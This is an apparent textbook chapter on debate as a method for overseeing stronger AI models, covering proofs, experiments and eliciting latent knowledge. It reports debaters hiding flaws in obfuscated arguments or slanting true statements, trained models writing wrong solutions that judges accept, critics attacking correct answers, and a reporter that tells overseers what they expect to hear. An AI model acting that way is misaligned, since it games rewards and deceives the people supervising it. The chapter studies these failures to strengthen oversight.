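Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries and the judge has time for about a dozen simple steps. One model, the claimant, says the entries add up to 51,300, and another, the challenger, disagrees. Adding up the ledger would take 1,023 additions, so the judge makes the claimant state the sum of the first 512 entries and the sum of the last 512. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to 51,300. The challenger then picks the half it disputes, and the claimant has to split that half the same way.

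Each round halves the number of entries in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left. The judge looks up that entry in the ledger, and the claimant wins if it stated the entry correctly. In total, the judge does ten additions and reads one entry.

A claimant that gives a false total must also give a false sum for at least one half. Suppose it claims 51,300 when the true total is 51,200, with halves of 25,900 and 25,300. Its two sums must add up to 51,300, so they can't both be correct. It can put the whole error in one half, by saying 26,000 and 25,300, or spread it over both. The challenger picks a false half, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. By the end, the claimant is defending a false statement about a single entry, which the judge can see is false. A claimant whose total is right can state correct sums at every split, and no challenger can beat it.

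This works only if the challenger can tell which half is wrong, which it can do by adding up the ledger once and keeping the partial sums. A challenger that can't add has to guess, and if the claimant always keeps the error in one half, the challenger needs ten correct guesses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the total had a 50% chance of being right before the debate, a win for the claimant against such a challenger raises that chance to only 50.02%. Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, made the general point in an interview with Filan that the outcome of a debate is evidence for an answer only if the opponent plays reasonably well.

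A capable challenger chooses between two halves ten times, which gives the judge ten bits, just enough to single out one entry among 1,024. These bits save the judge about a thousand additions, though they would be useless to someone who had already added up the ledger.

### Problems in PSPACE

The same halving works for much larger problems. Irving and colleagues use it to count prime numbers. No computer could test every number up to $2^{300}$, but a debate about how many of them are prime takes only about 300 rounds. The judge does one addition in each round and a quick test of one number at the end.

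A judge limited to polynomial time can answer the questions in the complexity class P without help. If a model proposes solutions and the judge only checks them, the judge can handle the larger class NP. Adding a challenger, and letting the number of turns grow polynomially with the length of the question, extends this to PSPACE, the class of all problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an enormous number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays small. Two programs can debate who would win from a Go position by playing it out, and the judge only has to know the rules.

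Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the correct answer when both debaters play optimally. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and that the judge makes no mistakes. For real models and people, they assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds.

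A second debater helps when the computation being judged relies on human judgement. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge who questions a single untrusted prover can also verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But Shamir's method uses the exact definition of the computation, and nobody can write down the program behind a person's judgement. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not inspected. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, whereas the theorem about debate remains true for them.

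### Debaters with limited time

Real debaters don't have unlimited computation. In the prime-counting debate, an honest challenger might need an impossible amount of time to find which half is wrong. In what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

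In the simplest version, the claimant writes out every step of its argument. The challenger points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a model drafted a long legal contract, for example, it would have to justify every passage, but a person would only have to examine the disputed one. The challenger can find an error by rechecking each step, which takes about as long as carrying out the argument did.

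Raters don't always agree, so in another version the claimant predicts how they would answer. Suppose the claimant is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of raters would agree. If the challenger objects, raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

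This version requires that the final conclusion not be too sensitive to human answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the conclusion must change by at most $K\delta$, where $K$ is a constant. Without this limit, a thousand errors of a tenth of a percentage point each could add up to a completely different conclusion. The number of human judgements is a constant proportional to $K^2$, but it can be large. With the numbers in the published protocol, it is about 20 million even for $K = 1$. The protocol guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

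These theorems also define the correct answer as whatever people would answer. If all the raters share a misconception about chemistry, the debater that predicts the misconception wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

Their main restriction is that the claimant must write out a complete argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. When it is too long, the debaters have to go back to splitting claims into parts and exploring only one branch, as they did with the ledger.

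### Flaws that nobody can find

Splitting claims into parts has a serious weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). They had people debate physics problems before human judges, and a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one couldn't say where the argument failed.

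For example, suppose a claimant says that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The claimant divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and says that neither contains a factor. A fast test shows the challenger that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. So the challenger knows that at least one of the two statements is false, but can't tell which. If it could pick a false statement in every round, it could factor the number. A challenger that guesses would need about a thousand correct guesses in a row for a 2048-bit number.

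Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the challenger might convince the judge that a mistake in the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor. The judge would then learn very little from the failure to find a factor.

The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater keeps adding claims that sound reasonable, would probably be true if its answer were right, and have about an even chance of being true otherwise. Enough of these claims together support the wrong answer, and some are bound to be false, but the debater doesn't know which ones either.

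Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, one side tells the judge that each step is very probably right, and the other says there is a mistake somewhere. Spot checks rarely help, because if one of a million steps is wrong, checking 1,000 at random finds it 0.1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their limited computation. The argument must be short enough to check, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong, which is the property later protocols rely on.

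### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to debate further and marks the estimator's probability as too high or too low. It gains points in proportion to the size of the error if it is right about the direction, and loses points if it is wrong. Human judgement settles the last subclaim.

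Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only pick one at random, and nine times out of ten it picks a true one, for which the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The estimator therefore loses very little by not finding the flaw, whereas under the older rules a challenger that had to guess would have picked the wrong subclaim nine times out of ten.

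For every strategy a dishonest prover might use, the theorem guarantees an estimator that keeps the prover's average score low. The estimator's computation is the prover's times a multiple that includes $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for small splits. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to build it, because the construction uses the correct answers. Training would have to find the estimator.

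An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim, and its argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if giving each subclaim a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong changes the conclusion with a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so $\rho$ is 10. If it needs only a majority, and two thirds of the subclaims support it, $\rho$ is about 4, however many there are. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

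The judge can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, so the protocol rejects both. A prover that has the right answer may therefore lose because it can't find a stable argument for it.

The result also assumes an equilibrium in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then finds a nearly optimal response to it. In such an equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly if nearly all of them have stable arguments that it can find and defend. This guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so the verdict on any one may be wrong. The result is more useful for training a model than for settling a single important question.

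### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced this average with a guarantee for each question. In its protocol, the claimant splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks one subclaim at random for the next round.

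For example, suppose the claimant says that most of the 99 published papers on a question support its view, and lists 66 of them as support. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has more than a one in four chance of finding a wrongly listed one. But if the claimant lists only 50, a single mistake could overturn the majority, so the challenger can object that the argument is too fragile.

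The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. It calculates how often to pick each one from the way they combine to support the conclusion. If every split has a sensitivity of at most $\rho$, which is the same quantity as in the stability condition, a false claim fails after $d$ rounds with a probability of at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, the chance that one debate catches a false claim is 1 in 1,024. An honest claimant with a correct answer wins every time, so a single loss is enough to reject a claim. About 4,700 debates, with one human judgement each, would catch a false claim 99% of the time. If every claim split into 99 subclaims, checking all the final subclaims would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

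Honesty is a dominant strategy here, so it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. A dominant strategy should be easier to reach in training than an equilibrium in which the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. The claimant must still be able to answer every subclaim and find splits within the sensitivity limit.

Li and colleagues also prove that this protocol is close to the best possible if human judgement is a black box. When every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, the challenger and judge together must consult the black box on the order of $\rho^d$ times to decide reliably. In the ledger example, the total is right only if both halves are right, so $\rho$ is 2, and ten rounds give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, the number of entries. A challenger can read every entry and expose the error in one debate, or pick halves at random and expect to need about a thousand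 debates, so either way the number of checks is about the number of entries.

Mathematical proofs have the same structure, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Robust arguments may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally capable models, at least one of which is truthful. No method with a single prover can efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box. But if the result stays the same when a small share $\varepsilon$ of the black box's answers are wrong, a judge can verify it with one prover by spot-checking a number of answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The version of the method that needs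 this number of checks protects only against provers with limited computation. The method also needs an exact description of the computation in advance, whereas a debater can decide how to split its claim during the debate.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge must read. Suppose a computation consists of $s$ logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate. The challenger names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits. The judge reads those bits, the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of

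$$\log_2 s + 3 \text{ bits}.$$

That is about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

If the answer depends on every one of the $n$ bits in the question, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. This is because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, could look at fewer than $2^\ell$ different places across all the values those bits might take, and all $n$ bits of the question must be among those places. The paper proves that a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits is enough for any problem in PSPACE.

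These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computation, and nobody has worked out the corresponding numbers for debaters with limited computation. The transcript may be enormous, even though the judge reads very little of it. Every bit also counts equally, so reading the output of a logic gate, which takes no thought, counts the same as deciding whether a contract clause is enforceable, which may take a lawyer all day.

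### True statements with another purpose

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can influence the judge in unwanted ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true statements a debater makes, or how it frames them. For example, a model that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests somebody neglected its maintenance. The judge could then form an opinion about who is to blame, even though the question was only about safety.

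Holland and colleagues study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate designed for noisy human judgement. That protocol has to tolerate small inaccuracies, because even honest debaters can only estimate how people would answer. A debater can therefore slant its statements slightly without becoming noticeably more likely to lose, and the effect accumulates over many rounds. As a partial remedy, they let the challenger object to a consistent slant across several rounds, which requires more work from the judge. The change limits the strategy they analysed, but doesn't ensure that a transcript is free of other hidden purposes.

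### Facts outside the debate

No protocol can settle a question if neither debater has the relevant facts and the judge can't check them. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip whose result nobody reveals. Even if both debaters have seen the coin, the judge hears "heads" from one and "tails" from the other and can't tell who is right.

A photograph of the coin would settle the matter, but only if the judge could tell it was genuine. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to show the judge small parts of a source that is too large to read, such as a long document or the whole internet, as long as they can't fake what they show. The judge then gains Shannon information from the source, as well as help in finding the relevant part. Such a debate could help the chemistry rater work out the yield that theory predicts for a reaction. To establish what one flask actually yielded last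 Tuesday, the debaters would need a laboratory record that the rater had reason to trust.

Debate also has difficulty with knowledge that a model can't break into steps. Barnes told Filan that a model may rely on a rule of thumb simply because it worked throughout the training data. To check that it did, a judge might have to go through all the data. Barnes and Christiano note that human experts, too, are often justifiably confident in conclusions they couldn't support with a written argument that a layperson could verify. A model might recognise a dangerous reaction as an experienced chemist does, and still lose to an opponent who gave a wrong answer with an argument the judge could follow.

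## What judges gain from debate in experiments

To test whether debate helps real judges, researchers use questions with known answers and compare how often a judge gets them right with and without a debate. The meaning of an improvement depends on what the judge lacked. In some experiments, the debaters have read a text that the judge can't see. In others, the judge and debaters see the same question, but the judge is worse at working out the answer.

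If the debaters quote from a text the judge cannot see, the transcript would give new information even to a judge with unlimited computation. A well-defined mathematics problem already determines its answer, so debate about such a question can only help the judge use information that the question already contains. Only experiments without hidden facts therefore test the claim that computation can make such information usable.

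Many questions fall in between. If two models argue about the history of supersonic aircraft, the judge sees the same question they do, but the question doesn't contain the answer, and the debaters may remember facts the judge never learned. Mathematics, code and logic puzzles are cleaner tests of computation.

### A story the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, argue about science fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers, with one debater defending each, and the judge hadn't read the story. A debater could show the judge up to 250 characters of verified quotation per turn. The judge's score was

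$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The first term is the loss that defines usable information, with its sign reversed. A judge should therefore continue only if another round seems likely to be worth more than 0.05 bits.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference in accuracy between the two methods. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a difference with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where they generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive.

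| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

If the answers and errors are evenly balanced, raising judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% increases the information in a verdict from about 0.03 to 0.47 bits. The judges couldn't have gained this information by thinking longer, because the stories were fiction. They also needed the verified quotations because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

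More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found a similar contrast when they trained models. Debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a single adviser to persuade produced no such gain.

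### When everyone sees the question

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of question in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with language models as both debaters and judges. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate helped judges who couldn't see the article, but they did no better than judges who could read it. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering alone.

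Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks, but the comparison is weak because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore be right only half the time. If the adviser instead chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would also be right 90% of the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, observe that always trusting the model would therefore beat most oversight methods on judge accuracy, even though it involves no oversight.

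One proposed measure is how much better a model does by telling the truth. If a judge would believe a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.29$. In a small test on school mathematics, debate scored higher than every alternative, and a single adviser whom the judge could question scored lower than no adviser.

A related baseline is to ask the debaters' model the question several times and take its most common answer. The table above does not include this comparison. It is a fair test of whether debate is worth using for someone who only wants the answer. But the most common answer would be a poor training signal, because it would reward the student for producing the answers it already tends to produce.

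In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, when a single adviser chose which answer to argue for, the judge was just as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less likely to accept right answers but much more likely to reject wrong ones.

### A critic that the judge can check

The clearest evidence that debate can make computation usable comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026). The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A strong model proposed a solution, and a copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the strong model nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment.

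They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but scores only about 42% on macro-F1. The table compares debate with a single adviser that argues for its own solution. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of the transcripts.

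| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, one adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

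With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it mostly made the judge better at rejecting wrong solutions. The critic could name an input that made a program fail, or an example that contradicted a proposed rule. A weaker model can often check such a case, even though finding one takes work.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this generation-verification gap wasn't enough by itself to make debate help.

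With only five pairs, other explanations are possible. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, and *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues' June update with mathematics problems, describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of judge ability.

Two other results limit how much of the gain can be credited to debate itself. The critic's first message produced nearly all the gain, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who benefited scored within about 3 points of the critic, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The judge would matter more if training had given the critic an incentive to mislead.

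### Training debaters to win

A judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards, as in the original proposal for debate. This demands much more of the judge, because the student can learn which arguments the judge wrongly accepts.

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated this pressure without training by choosing the most successful of up to 20 attempts. On ten programming questions, choosing solutions the judge favored lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions, and adding a critic removed this effect.

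In July 2026, Wells and colleagues published an update on using debate in reinforcement learning. One model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a critic, trained at the same time, argued about them before a much smaller judge. Solutions became more accurate. As the researchers had hoped, the improvement was between the improvements from training with one adviser and from training on the true answers. But the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

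Accuracy could still rise because correct solutions only have to be rewarded more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions then get no reward, but they are still four times as likely to get one as wrong solutions are. The verdicts would be useful for training even though nobody should rely on them individually. The main results came from single training runs, and the team had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the single-adviser prompts.

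Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported better results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy.

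The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. Adding the critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers. The weak-to-strong experiments instead measure the gap from the supervisor's own accuracy. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, so by that measure training with a critic recovered about 76% of the gap and training without one about 56%.

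The student therefore became better than its judge at these problems under both methods. Debate's main advantage was that the student stayed better. If a developer can't tell when to stop training, that is more useful than two extra points at the peak.

The two studies differ less on exploitation than their headline results suggest. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, a critic free to write at length won almost every debate, so they limited critiques to 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge by default without such restrictions. Even with the limit, the critic learned to attack correct solutions despite instructions to confirm them, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution.

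They suggest that the other team's problems were too easy, so the critic had little to learn except persuasion. Speaking order may also have mattered. In Wells and colleagues' longer debates, the critic spoke last. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and added a rebuttal, the model that had proposed the solution spoke last, and the judge became more reliable.

It is not yet clear whether the critic needs training. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may do better than a trained one, but the fixed critics that Kenton and colleagues tried were no better than no critic at all.

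In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that debate has no advantage over single-model feedback if both debaters learned from identical data. In the 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles and still found an advantage. Young's model concerns differences in knowledge, but a critic with the same knowledge can use its computation to look for an error instead of a solution.

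### When the gap grows

Most experiments use one or a few pairs of models, so they can't show how oversight changes as the student pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared many pairs using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If a supervisor's rating for a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the supervisor's chance of winning is

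$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A supervisor rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. A model's general rating can differ from its rating in a particular game, and Engels and colleagues measured how the game rating depends on the general one. In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, more capable models were better judges but weren't better at misleading judges. In a game about hiding malicious code, general ability helped the attacker more than the supervisor.

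"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, when the overseer was 400 Elo points below the model it oversaw in general ability. These estimates allow a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, where that helps. All the rates fall further for larger gaps. But the debates had two sides, so a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. More capable judges may also have known more of the answers beforehand, so their better results don't show how much they gained from the debates.

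### Human judges and weaker AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and AI judges. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In the human experiments, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With one adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't a significant change.

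The AI judges started without any assigned belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Every AI judge was more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so most of the AI judges had much less room to improve. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, so that about half started out wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other three large models barely changed. The claim about weaker AI models in the paper's title is therefore too broad. Instructed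 beliefs may also differ from sincere mistakes, because the judge may only be following its instructions.

These debates were mostly about facts that the human judges didn't know, and the debaters had no verified source to quote, so the judges had to decide which side's account was more believable. The result with human judges is encouraging for such questions, but it isn't evidence that debate helps people follow a computation they couldn't do themselves.

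A majority vote among human judges after the debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve further when the judges discussed the question with each other after the debate.

### What the judge believes beforehand

Debate relies on judges who can be persuaded by the better argument. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with people who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged claims more accurately after a debate than with a single adviser, but the gain was larger for people with mainstream views. Among those in the mainstream group who stayed wrong, confidence also rose more with a single adviser than with a debate.

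*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more ordinary situation, in which people see a model's answer and know that the model is usually right. In one study, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Seeing arguments for both answers beforehand made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

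They also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they talked to the model for more than one turn. Participants in the original experiment may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy stops working when the judge knows nothing that the model doesn't.

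Another reason for caution is that, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models were equally good at persuading people of true and false claims when those people had little confidence in their answers. False claims were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Each conversation involved only one model, so the results show the problem that an opposing debater would have to solve.

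### Discussion among equal models

"Debate" also refers to a different method, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The aim is to improve the answer rather than to supervise a model, and there is usually no weaker judge. Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that most of this method's benefit comes from taking a majority vote.

In their model, each participant updates its beliefs by counting the others' answers. If $p_t$ is a participant's belief in the correct answer after round $t$, and its neighbours' beliefs match its own on average, then

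$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything up to round } t] = p_t.$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. To see why it arises, imagine a participant's belief as an urn with six balls for the correct answer and four for a wrong one. It hears an answer from a similar participant, which is correct 60% of the time, and adds one matching ball. Its belief rises to 7/11 with probability 0.6 and falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4. The average is still

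$$0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{6}{11} = 0.6.$$

By contrast, a majority vote among three such participants with independent errors is right about 65% of the time, without any discussion.

Discussion can help if correct answers carry more weight than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the correct answer rises when participants report their confidence and are more confident when they are right. If correct answers added two balls to the urn and wrong ones added one, the average after one round would be about 61.8%. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both the martingale result and a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a majority vote under other conditions. The two results are compatible because they assume different ways of updating beliefs. The martingale model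 also counts answers without considering the arguments for them, so it leaves out the case in which one participant finds an error that the others can check.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that an ideal judge benefits from debate only if the debaters' messages contain information about the answer that the judge does not already have. When debaters are rewarded only for winning, there is always an equilibrium in which their messages contain no such information, so competition alone does not guarantee any improvement. Debaters rewarded for agreeing may drop the disagreements that would have corrected the judge.

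One experiment tested debate between two models on finding errors in other models' responses. A judge that always picked whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. Competitive debate instead did worse than the better model, by 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs of models. A collaborative version, in which the models supplied missing evidence and acknowledged each other's good points, did better than competing or seeking agreement.

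Their formal condition uses mutual information, so no message about a mathematics problem could meet it. If usable information replaced mutual information, a message would meet the condition if it contained a step that the judge could use but couldn't have found.

Models in a discussion don't always recognise such a step. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of three identical AI judges discussed their verdicts after a debate. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time.

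## Whether the model reports what it knows

Weak labels, outside checks and debate can all leave a student able to find answers that its supervisor can't, and the supervisor then depends on the student to report them. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, where latent knowledge is what a model uses internally but doesn't show in its output. In their example of the diamond in the vault, a developer could also train the model that predicts the camera's picture to answer questions about the diamond, but that training can have two very different results.

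### Two reporters

Suppose the developer adds a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions in ordinary language and can use everything the predictor computes. The developer trains it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hopes it will also answer truthfully when people can't tell.

The reporter could learn to be what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which looks up what the predictor has concluded about the diamond and puts it into human terms. Or it could learn to be a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and reports that belief. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way that nobody would notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator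 answers that it is safe.

A reporter can be a human simulator without any intention to deceive. The labels record people's judgements, so a reporter that reproduces those judgements has learned exactly what the labels contain.

### Counting the evidence in bits

Suppose the supervisor provides 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and that under either hypothesis about the reporter, 5% of labels differ from its answer through noise. The evidence that one label provides for the human simulator over the direct translator is

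$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{human simulator})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{direct translator})}.$$

When the supervisor is right, both reporters give the label a probability of 95%. The ratio is 1, so the label provides zero bits of evidence for distinguishing between them, and even ten million correct labels would provide none. Those labels would rule out many other reporters, such as one that answers at random, but which of these two the student learns would depend on its prior tendencies.

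Now suppose 200 of the labels are wrong because of a misconception that the human simulator reproduces. The simulator gives each wrong label a probability of 95%, and the direct translator gives it 5%. Each wrong label therefore counts $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ bits against the direct translator.

| Labels | Probability under the direct translator | Probability under the human simulator | Total evidence for the human simulator |
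|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 correct | 95% each | 95% each | 0 bits |
| 200 systematically wrong | 5% each | 95% each | About 850 bits |

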